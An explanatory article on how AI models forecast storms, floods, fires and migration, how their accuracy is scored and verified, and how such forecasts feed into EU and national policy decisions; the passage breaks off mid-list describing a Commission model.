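# AI forecasts of migration and natural disasters in democratic policymaking

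## What a forecast is, and the steps from a forecast to a law

A forecast is a statement of how likely a future event or quantity is, for a stated place and period. Governments use storm and flood forecasts to decide when to close roads, evacuate people and release relief money. They use migration forecasts to plan staffing, budgets and housing for asylum seekers. Weather services have issued public forecasts since the nineteenth century, whereas most national systems for forecasting migration date from the past two decades. In a 2026 handbook, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, described migration forecasting as improving but still scattered. By its count, at least 13 member countries regularly forecast asylum applications, but only Sweden and the United States forecast irregular border crossings, meaning those detected between official border points. Both fields now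 use machine learning, in which computer programs find patterns in past records, alongside older methods.

Some forecasts only help officials plan, while others feed into decisions with legal force. The EU, for example, now draws up a yearly migration outlook and considers it when deciding how much money and other help member states owe to the states under most pressure. How far an AI forecast can determine such a decision depends on what the forecast means and who acts on it.

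### Forecast, projection, scenario and early warning

A hydrologist makes a forecast when she gives a 30% chance that the river will top the quay in a certain town between Tuesday noon and Wednesday noon. *Predicting Irregular Migration* (Angenendt, Koch and Tjaden, 2023) defines a migration forecast similarly, as an estimate of the size of a movement, with a specific probability, during a defined future period. Agencies often publish the number without the probability. For example, the Swedish migration agency's forecast of its workload and spending, *Verksamhets- och utgiftsprognos, juli 2026* (Migrationsverket, 2026), gives headline figures of 4,200 asylum seekers in 2026 and 3,700 in 2027.

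A projection is an estimate of what will follow if stated assumptions hold. An engineer might calculate how many homes in a valley would flood in 2050 if heavy rain became 10% heavier and nobody raised the dykes. The engineer need not believe that either condition will come true. In April 2026, the UK's Office for National Statistics projected a population of 71 million by mid-2034 if net migration (arrivals minus departures) settles at 230,000 a year. Its previous projections had assumed 340,000. The 230,000 figure is a ten-year average that leaves out the three years to mid-2024, when the statisticians considered net migration unusually high. The office also publishes variants with high, low and zero net migration, and warns that none of these projections is a forecast.

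The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, has called that distinction unreasonable. It has a point, because the ONS itself recommends the projections for planning public finances, and a treasury that plans on one number is treating it as the most likely. *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, a text from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines a forecast as a projection that someone has branded "most likely". The distinction still matters when the numbers turn out wrong. If net migration falls to 100,000, a forecaster who predicted 230,000 was wrong, while the ONS statisticians may have calculated correctly from a mistaken assumption.

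A scenario is a description of a possible future, with no probability attached, that people use to test plans. The IPCC's 2022 glossary, which Disaster Risk Gateway reproduces, states, "Scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts". Emergency planners might rehearse a dyke breach at night with the power out and the main bridge closed, even if nobody thinks it likely. Migration Data Portal's *Future migration trends* describes migration scenarios as "what if" thought experiments. Its examples include two futures that the OECD imagined for 2030. In one, countries meet the UN's development goals; in the other, conflict spreads, international cooperation breaks down, and migration is lower.

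An early warning is a signal that a harmful event is becoming more likely, given in time to act. Rising river levels upstream and soaked ground justify an alert to the towns below, even before anyone can tell how high the water will come. For migration, Bijak's *From Uncertainty to Policy* gives examples of models for Syria and Ukraine that estimate the probability of significant events in the number of asylum applications lodged in Europe. Policymakers also have to heed a warning. Angenendt and colleagues find that before the large arrivals of 2015 there were plenty of signs that more people would move from Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey towards the EU, but politicians were not paying attention to them.

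Official usage is looser than these definitions. The Finnish Immigration Service (2026) calls the same figures "projections" and "forecasts" in consecutive sentences. The Dutch migration directorate, Directoraat-Generaal Migratie (2026), expresses the range around its forecast as four "scenarios", from minimum to maximum. Checking the assumptions behind a number is therefore safer than relying on its label.

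In February, Sweden's migration agency, Migrationsverket (2026), forecast 28,500 asylum applications for 2027. In April it cut the figure by 23,000, to 5,500. It attributed the cut to one new assumption, that a government return programme would be in place by March 2027, when the EU's temporary protection for Ukrainians was then due to lapse. Ukrainians who joined the programme could stay for up to two years without applying for asylum. The revised forecast was largely a projection of the effects of a policy that the government had not yet adopted.

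Lead time is the time between a forecast and the event it concerns. Flood forecasters usually work with hours or days. For migration, the OECD puts the limit of useful prediction at 12 to 18 months. Forecasts tend to improve as lead time shrinks, partly because some of the outcome is already known. *Swedish Migration Board publishes forecasts, with a rise in voluntary returns*, a notice from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), records that in October 2025 Sweden expected 5,500 applications in 2026. Sweden had lowered the forecast to 5,000 by February and to 4,200 by late July, when it had more than half a year of actual applications to count.

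### Two ways to build a model

A model based on physical laws starts from the present state of the world. For a flood, forecasters estimate how much water is in the river, the soil and the reservoirs, and add the rain they expect. A computer then applies equations for how water moves. One equation requires that all the water entering a stretch of river either stays there, flows out, soaks away or evaporates. The computer repeats the calculation in small time steps until it reaches the day in question. Because the equations also hold for very large storms, forecasters can use the model to estimate a flood higher than any on record, although errors in the starting measurements carry through to the result.

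A machine-learning model starts from past records instead. A training program takes years of rainfall and river levels and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the river levels the model calculates are close to the recorded ones. Nobody has to program in the rule that water runs downhill. Angenendt and colleagues describe the same procedure for migration. Researchers collect data on past movements, test several algorithms to see which best reproduces them, and use that one to predict future movements. They do not need a prior theory of which factors matter most, which helps when data are plentiful and theories disagree.

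The drawbacks come from the same source. A model trained on one region or crisis generally does not transfer to another, and users often cannot tell which factors produced a given result (the "black box" problem). Rare events are also hard to forecast from past monthly counts. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus still under migration pressure despite fall in irregular crossings* (2026) mentions that about 72,000 people entered the Spanish city of Ceuta from Morocco on 30 and 31 July 2026, and such counts are little help in anticipating an event like that.

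Flood forecasters can use either approach or combine them, but migration forecasters have no physical laws to work from. Their "gravity models" borrow Newton's idea that attraction grows with mass and weakens with distance, but researchers estimate the strength of each effect by fitting the model to past data. Agent-based models simulate individuals who decide whether and where to move, using rules that researchers have to supply. Angenendt and colleagues judge that none of these tools could have given useful numbers on refugees from Ukraine before the fighting started in February 2022. They think models from other conflicts could plausibly have helped to estimate where people would go once it had started.

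### How to score a probability

If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a flood, neither a flood nor its absence proves the forecast wrong. A probability can only be judged alongside many others. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. On days when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of a flood, a flood comes about 30% of the time.

The usual measure of overall quality is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

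Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Take four invented flood warnings for one town:

| Warning | Stated probability | Flood? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.8 | Yes (1) | 0.04 |
| April | 0.3 | No (0) | 0.09 |
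| October | 0.1 | No (0) | 0.01 |
| November | 0.6 | No (0) | 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.50, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of 0.125. Most of that score comes from November, when the forecaster rated a flood more likely than not and none occurred.

A Brier score of 0.125 is good or bad only in comparison with an alternative. Floods followed one warning in four, so someone who had said 25% every time would have scored 0.1875, which is worse. Those forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated, since floods followed 25% of them, but useless for telling March from October. Good forecasts are calibrated and also separate dangerous days from safe ones, and the Brier score improves with both.

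Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 30% but announces 60% to be cautious raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

Four warnings are far too few to test calibration. A river gauge gives a new outcome every day, but Sweden's asylum total gives only one a year. A forecast of 4,200 applicants with no probability attached has no Brier score. If 5,000 people apply, the error is 800, and the forecast gives no indication of whether an error that large was to be expected.

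A false alarm is a warning or automatic action followed by no event. The number of false alarms depends partly on the action threshold, the probability at which someone has decided to act, so the same forecasts can produce more or fewer of them. With a threshold of 50%, the town in the table would have evacuated its riverside in March and November, and November would have been a false alarm. At 20% it would also have evacuated in April, a second false alarm. At 90% it would have had no false alarms, but people would still have been at home when the March flood came.

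### The chain from data to law

Between a measurement and a law lie several steps, which different people normally take.

| Step | Who normally acts | Flood | Asylum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Measuring and registering bodies | A river authority reads its gauges | Border guards and asylum offices register people |
| Forecast | Technical specialists | Hydrologists calculate the chance of a flood | Analysts estimate next year's applications |
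| Advice | Expert officials | Civil protection staff explain which streets would flood | An agency sets out what it would need in beds and staff |
| Action threshold | Ministers, councils or senior officials | They settle the probability that justifies evacuation | They settle the number of applicants that justifies opening new centres |
| Executive decision | A mayor, minister or government | The mayor orders the evacuation | The minister opens the centres |
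| Legislation | An elected parliament | It defines the mayor's emergency powers | It sets asylum rules and votes the money |

The first step is to define what to count, which requires judgment. In the European Commission's *The European Annual Asylum and Migration Report (2025)*, the figures for irregular border crossings are counts of detections, so a person can be counted twice if guards detect them twice.

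Sweden shows how the later steps connect. The government instructs Migrationsverket to deliver forecasts four times a year and to comment on them in relation to the budget. The agency converts the number of people it expects into a spending forecast, which is 14.8 billion kronor across all its appropriations in 2026 and 13.7 billion in 2027. In its July forecast, it assumed that the EU would extend temporary protection for Ukrainians by another year, which was the main reason it added about 1.3 billion kronor to expected spending in 2028. The agency sets out the extra funding it needs in a separate document, *Budgetunderlag 2027–2029* (2026). The government then proposes a budget and parliament votes on it. The budget also affects the forecasts, because the agency plans its November forecast around the September budget bill.

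The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. A law lays down general rules, and a decision applies them to a particular case or year. Regulation 2024/1351 on managing asylum and migration, which the European Parliament and the Council, where member states' ministers sit, adopted in May 2024, is a law. Under it, as the European Commission explains, the Commission decides each year which member states are under migratory pressure, and the Council sets the solidarity pool, the yearly total of relocations, money and other help for those states. Both are implementing decisions, which are binding but apply a law already passed. In the second yearly round, which opened in November 2026, the Commission named Greece, Cyprus, Italy and Spain. According to The Brussels Times' *EU lists nations under migratory pressure as illegal crossings decline sharply*, the Council must now fix the size of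 the 2027 pool and each state's share, which become legally binding on adoption. The Parliament voted on the regulation but does not vote on the yearly decisions. Constitutional law determines how much a legislature may delegate in this way.

The action threshold is the easiest step to overlook. Where it should lie depends on the expense and disruption of acting and on the losses it prevents, which river gauges don't measure. A legislature can also make the threshold a trigger by writing it into a rule, so that reaching it releases money or starts measures without a new decision by a mayor or minister.

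Which of these steps may a machine's output settle, and which must elected people decide? Forecasters can check whether a model's 30% is reliable by looking at what happened on the days it gave that figure, if there are enough of them. This check cannot establish whether 30% is the right threshold for evacuating a hospital, because that depends on how the people responsible weigh the danger of moving patients against the danger of leaving them where they are.

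## How AI forecasts storms, floods and fires, and how accurate it is

Storm forecasts are among the easiest to check because the storm either arrives within days or doesn't. Until 2022, the leading forecasts came from models based on physical laws. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, finds that AI models trained on past weather now match or beat those models on most average scores. But averages mostly reflect ordinary days, and governments need forecasts most on extreme ones. The review finds that the better kind of model for extreme weather depends on the hazard, the region and the lead time.

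### How an AI weather model works

Developers train AI weather models on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. Most use ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre fed decades of measurements from weather stations, balloons and satellites into a physics-based model, which estimated conditions wherever nobody had measured them. This produced a three-dimensional record of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity around the globe.

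During training, the model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and calculates the state six or twelve hours later. The training program then adjusts the model to bring its result closer to the ERA5 record for that later time. To make a forecast, the operator enters the current state of the atmosphere. The model calculates the next state, then repeats the calculation from there. With six-hour steps, a 15-day forecast takes 60 rounds. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) gives the running time as under a minute on one of the company's specialised chips, whereas a physics-based global model needs hours on a supercomputer.

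One run of a forecasting model gives one possible future. To get probabilities, forecasters run the model many times with small variations, then count the results. They call this set of runs an ensemble. If 300 of 1,000 runs bring hurricane-force winds to a port, the forecast gives a 30% chance of those winds. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, the design behind Google DeepMind's hurricane model. FGN varies its runs by using several separately trained networks and making small random changes to their calculations. The networks learn the form of these changes in training. Google DeepMind went from 50 runs per forecast in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026. An outcome with a 1% chance would appear in about 10 of 1,000 runs, but a set of 50 would miss it more often than not.

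Developers trained many of the early models to minimise squared error, which has an awkward side effect. Suppose an afternoon will reach either 36°C or 42°C, with even chances. The single number with the lowest expected squared error is 39°C, a temperature that will not occur. Models trained this way therefore smooth out extremes. FGN's developers used a different measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities:

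CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here y is the outcome, F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than x, and 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds up the Brier score for every possible threshold, and lower is better. A forecast of 39°C scores 3 whether the temperature turns out to be 36°C or 42°C. An ensemble with half its runs at 36°C and half at 42°C scores 1.5 in either case, so training on this score rewards a realistic spread.

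### Hurricanes

To forecast hurricanes, Google DeepMind added records of nearly 5,000 historical storms to its model's training data. It published the results in *Nature* in August 2026. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model predicted path, strength and the extent of winds with an average gain of more than a day of lead time, so its three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Three days ahead, its average error was about 100 km in position and 11 knots (20 km/h) in top wind speed.

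The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) tests such models against its own official forecasts. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Every six hours, forecasters predict the position of a storm's centre and the strength of its winds up to five days ahead. After the season, staff compare each forecast with the "best track", a reconstruction of what the storm did. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official position forecasts were off by an average of 37 km at 12 hours ahead and 300 km at five days ahead.

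Some seasons' storms are easier than others, so the NHC also reports skill, the percentage improvement over a simple baseline:

Skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a statistical model that extrapolates from the storm's current motion and the tracks of past storms, without using information about the surrounding atmosphere. At two days, the official Atlantic track forecasts had a skill of 72%, meaning their errors were about 28% of the baseline's. Google DeepMind's model was the only one in the comparison to beat the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and it did so by a small margin.

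The AI model's lead grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, covers storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. It reports that the model's position errors were up to 30% smaller than the NHC's at five days, and that its errors on strength were about the same. Those figures include no Atlantic hurricanes. WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026) reports that the Atlantic's only hurricane, Isaias, came in October, while the Pacific had its most active season on record.

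Google DeepMind's model also did better than conventional models on Isaias. It predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, while conventional models at first predicted southeastern Louisiana, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). One storm is weak evidence, however, as both an NHC official and Google DeepMind cautioned after the model's success with Hurricane Melissa in 2025 (Freedman, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, 2025).

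A storm's strength is harder to forecast than its path. Large-scale winds steer a storm, but its strength depends on processes close to its core. In *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, Kieu (2026) points out that much of a hurricane's development happens over the open ocean, where direct measurements are sparse. In September 2026, Hurricane Polo grew from a tropical storm to Category 5, the top of the scale, within 24 hours.

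AI has helped forecasters predict some cases of rapid strengthening. About three days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, Google DeepMind's model made forecasters at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) unusually confident that the storm would strengthen fast. They forecast a Category 5 hurricane while Melissa was still in Category 1. Even so, the NHC's average errors in forecasting the strength of Atlantic storms were larger that year than in the previous five years. To explain this, Cangialosi and colleagues point to the many storms that strengthened rapidly.

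An outside test found a similar gap between path and strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the insurer AXA and French research institutes, compared FGN with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, FGN gave a higher probability to the places where the storm went. But its peak winds were too weak, and the physics-based ensemble's were closer to the real ones. The team took FGN's winds from its global weather maps, while Google DeepMind also trained its cyclone version directly on storm records, which may explain why the company's own figures on strength look better.

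ECMWF's AI model had a worse problem, with forecasts of storm strength that Local 10 describes as less accurate than assuming typical past behaviour. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* attributes this to a grid too coarse to resolve a storm's core and a training method that smooths the strongest winds. The centre's remedy is a second machine-learning system that estimates the first one's error and corrects for it. In tests on 2025 storms, the correction cut the error to about a third of its original size.

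NHC forecasters use models as guidance for their own forecast. The centre began using AI models in June 2025, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind's to some of the model blends its forecasters consult, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, a report from the AFP news agency. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. For Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii in September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its predicted track jumped back and forth while the official one moved steadily east. NHC forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for that steadiness, because a state can hardly order and cancel evacuations every six hours.

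### River floods

Flood forecasts depend on rain forecasts, and AI has had mixed results in forecasting heavy rain. In one study that Messori and colleagues review, the AI model GraphCast had the smallest average error for rainfall in Bangladesh one to three days ahead, but it was worse than two physics-based models at identifying extreme rain and gave more false alarms. Combining the two kinds of model often works better. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, researchers fed an AI model's global forecast into a detailed regional physics-based model. Forecasts of 400 mm of rain were useful 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the global forecast came from a physics-based model.

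River flow is harder to forecast where no gauge has ever recorded it, as is true of most of the world's watersheds. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2024) trained a single neural network on records from 5,680 gauges around the world. Its inputs were recent and forecast weather, plus fixed features of the land upstream such as slope, soil and climate. The network could then estimate the flow of an unmeasured river from its resemblance to measured ones.

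To test this, the researchers withheld some gauges from training, made forecasts for those rivers as if they had no gauges, and compared the forecasts with the withheld records. They repeated this with different groups until every gauge had been withheld. For extreme floods, forecasts made five days ahead were at least about as reliable as same-day estimates from GloFAS, the EU's global flood forecasting system. Reliability here combined the share of floods that were correctly identified with the share of alarms that were correct.

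Google was then publishing free forecasts for more than 80 countries, and by 2025 it reported covering about 150. Some aid funds now release money when floods are forecast. But rivers without gauges have no routine flow measurements to check the forecasts against, so confidence in those forecasts depends heavily on the test using gauges withheld from training.

### Wildfires and earthquakes

Traditional fire forecasts rate how easily a fire would spread in the expected heat, dryness and wind, so they can show high danger in a desert with almost nothing to burn. Di Giuseppe, McNorton and colleagues (2025), in *Global data-driven prediction of fire activity*, trained machine-learning models on satellite detections of actual fires, along with data on vegetation and sources of ignition. The models gave fewer false alarms, and better input data improved them more than a more complex algorithm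 did. They forecast the probability of fire in an area, but cannot predict when a particular power line will spark. The accuracy of wind forecasts is a further limit. Over California, according to Messori and colleagues, AI models matched global physics-based models on surface winds but were clearly less accurate than a more detailed regional one.

Nobody can forecast the day, place and size of a particular earthquake, with or without AI. Seismologists can estimate long-run probabilities, such as the US Geological Survey's estimate of a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area in the 30 years from 2014. They can also forecast how many aftershocks to expect after a large earthquake. Earthquake early warning systems detect earthquakes that have already started. Instruments near the source pick up the first waves, and people farther away get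 an alert seconds before the strong shaking.

### Events missing from the training data

As the climate warms, record-breaking weather becomes more common, and a model trained on past weather may have no examples of it. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation by training FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on different selections of the weather from 1979 to 2015. They then tested each version on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

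| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the examples, but no strong storms | About the same |
| Every example with a Category 3–5 storm | Far too weak |
| Strong storms in one ocean basin only | Some skill in that basin, but less than with all the data |

Removing a random quarter of the training data did little harm, so the missing strong storms must have caused the failure. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every run of the version trained without strong storms first weakened the hurricane and then left it at about Category 3. Nothing in the output indicated that this forecast was wrong, and everyday scores would not have exposed the fault because that version was as good as the others on ordinary weather.

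The versions trained without strong storms from only one basin did better because their training data included similar storms from elsewhere. Messori and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up by Sun's group on the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024. The rainfall was roughly twice the highest amount in the region's training data, but GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model forecast it up to eight days ahead. The group attributes this to similar weather from other regions in the training data.

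*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ECMWF's leading physics-based model on real record-breaking weather. For 2020 alone, the data included about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, each at one point on a grid of the world's land. The AI models were mostly more accurate over all days, but the physics-based model was more accurate on the records at nearly all lead times. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

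Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that this comparison is unfair. It used single-run AI models trained on squared error, so each gave an average of possible futures, like the 39°C above. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible future and can reach the extremes. They instead compared ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every run in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. For example, three and a half days before London's extreme heat of 19 July 2022, every physics-based run was too cool.

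Part of that gap comes from a known fault that forecasters can correct. The runs in ECMWF's ensemble are too similar to one another near the ground. After a standard statistical adjustment, only 9–16% of records exceeded every run. The AI ensembles still scored better on extremes overall, and they were well calibrated three days ahead. Records occurred about as often as WeatherNext 2 forecast, but 48% more often than the unadjusted physics-based ensemble forecast.

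The raw forecasts of single-run AI models may also be more informative than they look. If the temperature usually reaches 42°C when a model forecasts 39°C, forecasters can learn to read 39 as 42. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) judges each model after this kind of adjustment. On that basis, GraphCast and FuXi, two of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, outperformed the physics-based model in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. But if a model forecasts 39°C before both a 42°C day and a 46°C day, no adjustment of that number can distinguish the two.

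On record heat, the newest AI ensembles look better than the physics-based one, although the evidence comes from a single year. This does not overturn the experiment in which Sun and colleagues removed a whole class of storm from the training data. Both record studies count records separately for each place and calendar month, so an unusually warm March noon can qualify even if the training data include many hotter July days. Messori and colleagues report that the peer-reviewed literature largely lacks independent tests of AI ensembles on record-breaking events. Until such tests exist for storms and rain, forecasters have good reason to keep running physics-based models alongside the AI ones.

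### Checking the forecasts and supplying the data

Forecasters cannot fully explain why the AI models work. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that this makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable". Google DeepMind calls it an open question how its model gets storm strength right from a grid with squares 28 km wide. Forecasters therefore have to base their trust on the models' record, which builds up quickly. Even in 2025, a year with fewer forecasts than usual, the NHC issued 240 for the Atlantic, each with positions and wind speeds for several lead times. Political decisions also don't affect a hurricane's path, though they can affect how many people it kills. By contrast, a single policy assumption greatly changed Sweden's asylum forecast for 2027.

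The people who check AI forecasts are not always independent of the people who build the models. Lowry's 2026 figures come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Franklin co-wrote Google DeepMind's *Nature* paper, as did Cangialosi and Martinez, who wrote the NHC's verification report with two others. This matters less than in most fields because outsiders can repeat the comparison with the observed storm tracks, as Chalumeau and colleagues did.

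Public bodies also supply much of what the private models need. An intergovernmental centre produced ERA5, and Wessel and colleagues note that most AI models still take their starting conditions from physics-based systems that combine the latest observations. The first models to work directly from observations are appearing. Both kinds depend on observations, so a government that cut its weather balloons, ocean buoys or research flights would risk weakening private AI forecasts as well as its own.

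Weather services in turn depend on the companies. Google DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025, and the NHC could not count on getting some other AI models in time. In August 2026, Google DeepMind released the code and trained weights of WeatherNext 2 and its cyclone model, so any weather service with suitable computers can now run them without the company's permission. The release did not include WeatherNext 3, the experimental system whose storm tracks Google was showing on its website by September.

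## How AI forecasts migration, and how accurate it is

Developers train AI weather models on decades of measurements from around the world, but forecasters of irregular border crossings into the EU have only one public figure per route per month. These figures start in January 2009, so there were 188 for each route by August 2024. Data on asylum applications are richer, but they reflect office hours, court rulings and reporting rules as well as arrivals. Machine learning has nevertheless improved forecasts a few weeks ahead. There is much less evidence that it works a year ahead, which is the range governments need for their budgets.

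### The data and their faults

Frontex, the EU's border agency, publishes the figures on irregular border crossings. Guards count some people twice and miss others, and no EU system traces where people go after crossing. The figures also appear two to three months late. A forecast for the next 12 months may therefore have to extend 15 months past the last known figure, as Bosco, Minora and colleagues point out in *Supporting Migration Policies with Forecasts* (2025).

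National authorities send the EU's asylum agency (EUAA) provisional weekly counts of asylum applications by nationality. In 2019 these counts were 6% lower than the official statistics, according to *Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale* (Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin, 2020). They drop at Christmas and Easter, when some offices close, and in a sudden influx they cannot exceed the number of people that staff have time to register. Official statistics take longer, and Eurostat did not publish *Asylum applications in August 2026* (2026) until 16 November. Even the agency's yearly total for 2025 changed, from around 822,000 in March 2026, according to The Standard's *EU asylum applications dropped in 2025 but Iran concerns mount* (2026), an AFP news agency report, to about 827,000 in its mid-year review (EUAA, 2026).

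The number of asylum applications can also differ from the number of arrivals. In October 2024 the EU's top court ruled that being an Afghan woman is enough to qualify for refugee status. Many Afghan women who already lived in the EU, some of them with a weaker form of protection, then applied again. Applications by Afghans rose by 33% in 2025 even though first-time applications fell. Applications can also exceed detected arrivals because some applicants entered legally or crossed the border undetected. In the first half of 2026, guards on the Central Mediterranean route detected more Bangladeshis than any other nationality, yet Bangladeshis lodged far more asylum applications than there were detections.

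Researchers look for earlier signals in countries of origin. Carammia and colleagues used GDELT, a database of events drawn from news reports in about 100 languages. They scored 240 of its 316 event types by how likely each was to make people leave. A demonstration for rights counted +1, the use of chemical weapons +4 and a ceasefire −1. These scores are the researchers' own judgments, and the event counts depend on what journalists report. The index correlated only moderately (0.47) with the following year's asylum applications.

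Internet searches are another early signal. If more people in Syria look up "passport" or "Germany", some may be planning to leave. But Google publishes only the relative popularity of a topic, not how many people searched for it. The data also miss anyone offline. When Carammia and colleagues tested their model, about 65% of people in Turkey used the internet, compared with 1% in Eritrea. *Forecasting and New Technologies in Migration and Asylum Governance* (2025), EMN Luxembourg and EMN France's record of a workshop in Paris, includes a warning from Haodong Qi, a researcher at Malmö University, that intentions measured through Google searches do not correspond to actual migration. Qi said that a combination of many sources, including news events and detailed local climate data, had worked better for movements from Somalia to the EU.

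The EU's new asylum rules took effect on 12 June 2026. EUAA is redesigning its weekly reporting system to fit them and warns that some figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. Forecasters who train a model on data from before and after that date could mistake a change in reporting for a change in arrivals.

### The asylum agency's four-week model

The arrivals of 2015 and 2016 took European governments by surprise. The EU's asylum agency, then called the European Asylum Support Office, responded by developing a system to forecast applications up to four weeks ahead. Carammia and colleagues built a separate model for each pair of origin and destination countries, such as Syria and Germany or Nigeria and Italy, because the causes of migration differ between pairs. There are some 6,000 pairs, from about 200 countries of origin and 30 of destination.

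The system worked in four steps, which the computer repeated every week:

1. It searched the data for unusual changes. For example, it raised an alert if a series had averaged over 10% more in the past six weeks than in the past 24.
2. It estimated the delay between each series and asylum applications, since searches for "passport" might rise some weeks before applications do.
3. It used the previous 12 months of data to estimate how much weight each series deserved.
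4. It projected the series forward where necessary and calculated the applications for the next four weeks.

The third step is the hard one, because a year contains only 52 weeks and the system had hundreds of possible inputs. With so many inputs, some will match past applications by chance. The team therefore used a method called an elastic net, which penalises large weights. In simplified form, the computer looks for the weights that minimise

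(1/N) Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ (½ Σ|β| + ¼ Σβ²)

Here y is the recorded number of applications in a week, ŷ is the model's estimate, N is the number of weeks and β is the set of weights. The first part measures how badly the model fits the past. The second is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. The sum of absolute values drives the weights of unhelpful inputs to exactly zero. The sum of squares spreads the weight among inputs that rise and fall together, which makes the choice between them less arbitrary.

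To test the system, the team simulated a forecast for each week from April 2017 to September 2019, using only earlier data. It compared the results with a benchmark that extrapolates from past applications alone. For Syrians in Germany, one of the largest flows, the system's average error was 7%, compared with 15% for the benchmark. Of 43 pairs with enough applicants to judge, the team rated the system's forecasts very good for 30, good for four, and poor or very poor for nine. It rated the benchmark's forecasts very good for 11.

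These averages can hide large errors. Some are negative, which is possible only if overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. A forecaster who is 50% too high one week and 50% too low the next has an average error of zero on this measure. The results therefore show that most forecasts were not consistently too high or too low, but they do not show how far off the forecasts were in a typical week. The benchmark's errors were averaged in the same way, so comparing the two is still somewhat useful. Outsiders cannot easily recalculate the errors, because the weekly data belong to national authorities and are not public.

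The test also showed that the best predictors can change quickly. Until the summer of 2018, the best predictors of Syrian asylum applications in Germany included Greece's rate of granting asylum and Syrians' online searches about Egypt. Afterwards they included searches about Greece, Germany and passports, along with events in Turkey. Migration forecasters have no physical laws to rely on, so they have to keep re-estimating these relationships, which is one reason the team forecast no more than four weeks ahead.

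By November 2025 the agency was combining traditional statistical models, machine learning and analysis of events in countries of origin, according to its senior analyst Constantinos Melachrinos, who spoke at the Paris workshop. Experts from the member states then discuss the results and turn them into scenarios. Unlike most scenario planners, they rate some scenarios as more probable than others. EMN Luxembourg and EMN France, which organised the workshop, noted that few countries were yet willing to use machine learning in their national projections. France was developing new statistical models for its projections and hoped to have monthly forecasts reaching two years ahead by early 2027. That would go beyond the 12 to 18 months that the OECD considers the limit of useful prediction.

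### The Commission's one-year model

The EU's yearly migration outlook, which is used in deciding how much help member states owe one another, has to cover the whole coming year. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, has used machine learning to produce forecasts for the Commission since about 2023. Bosco and colleagues, most of whom work at the JRC, describe how its model forecasts irregular crossings on five routes.

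An earlier version forecast six months ahead, using data on many possible causes of migration. The team found that these forecasts were not consistently accurate, because useful and timely signals were hard to find. For the new version, it removed most of those data and added human judgment. The model consists of neural networks trained on past crossings, and their only other inputs are the year, the month and a number called the class. Analysts can add what they know about a war, a smuggling network or a new border deal only through the class.

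For past months, the team worked out the class with a simple rule:

- class 0 if x < s
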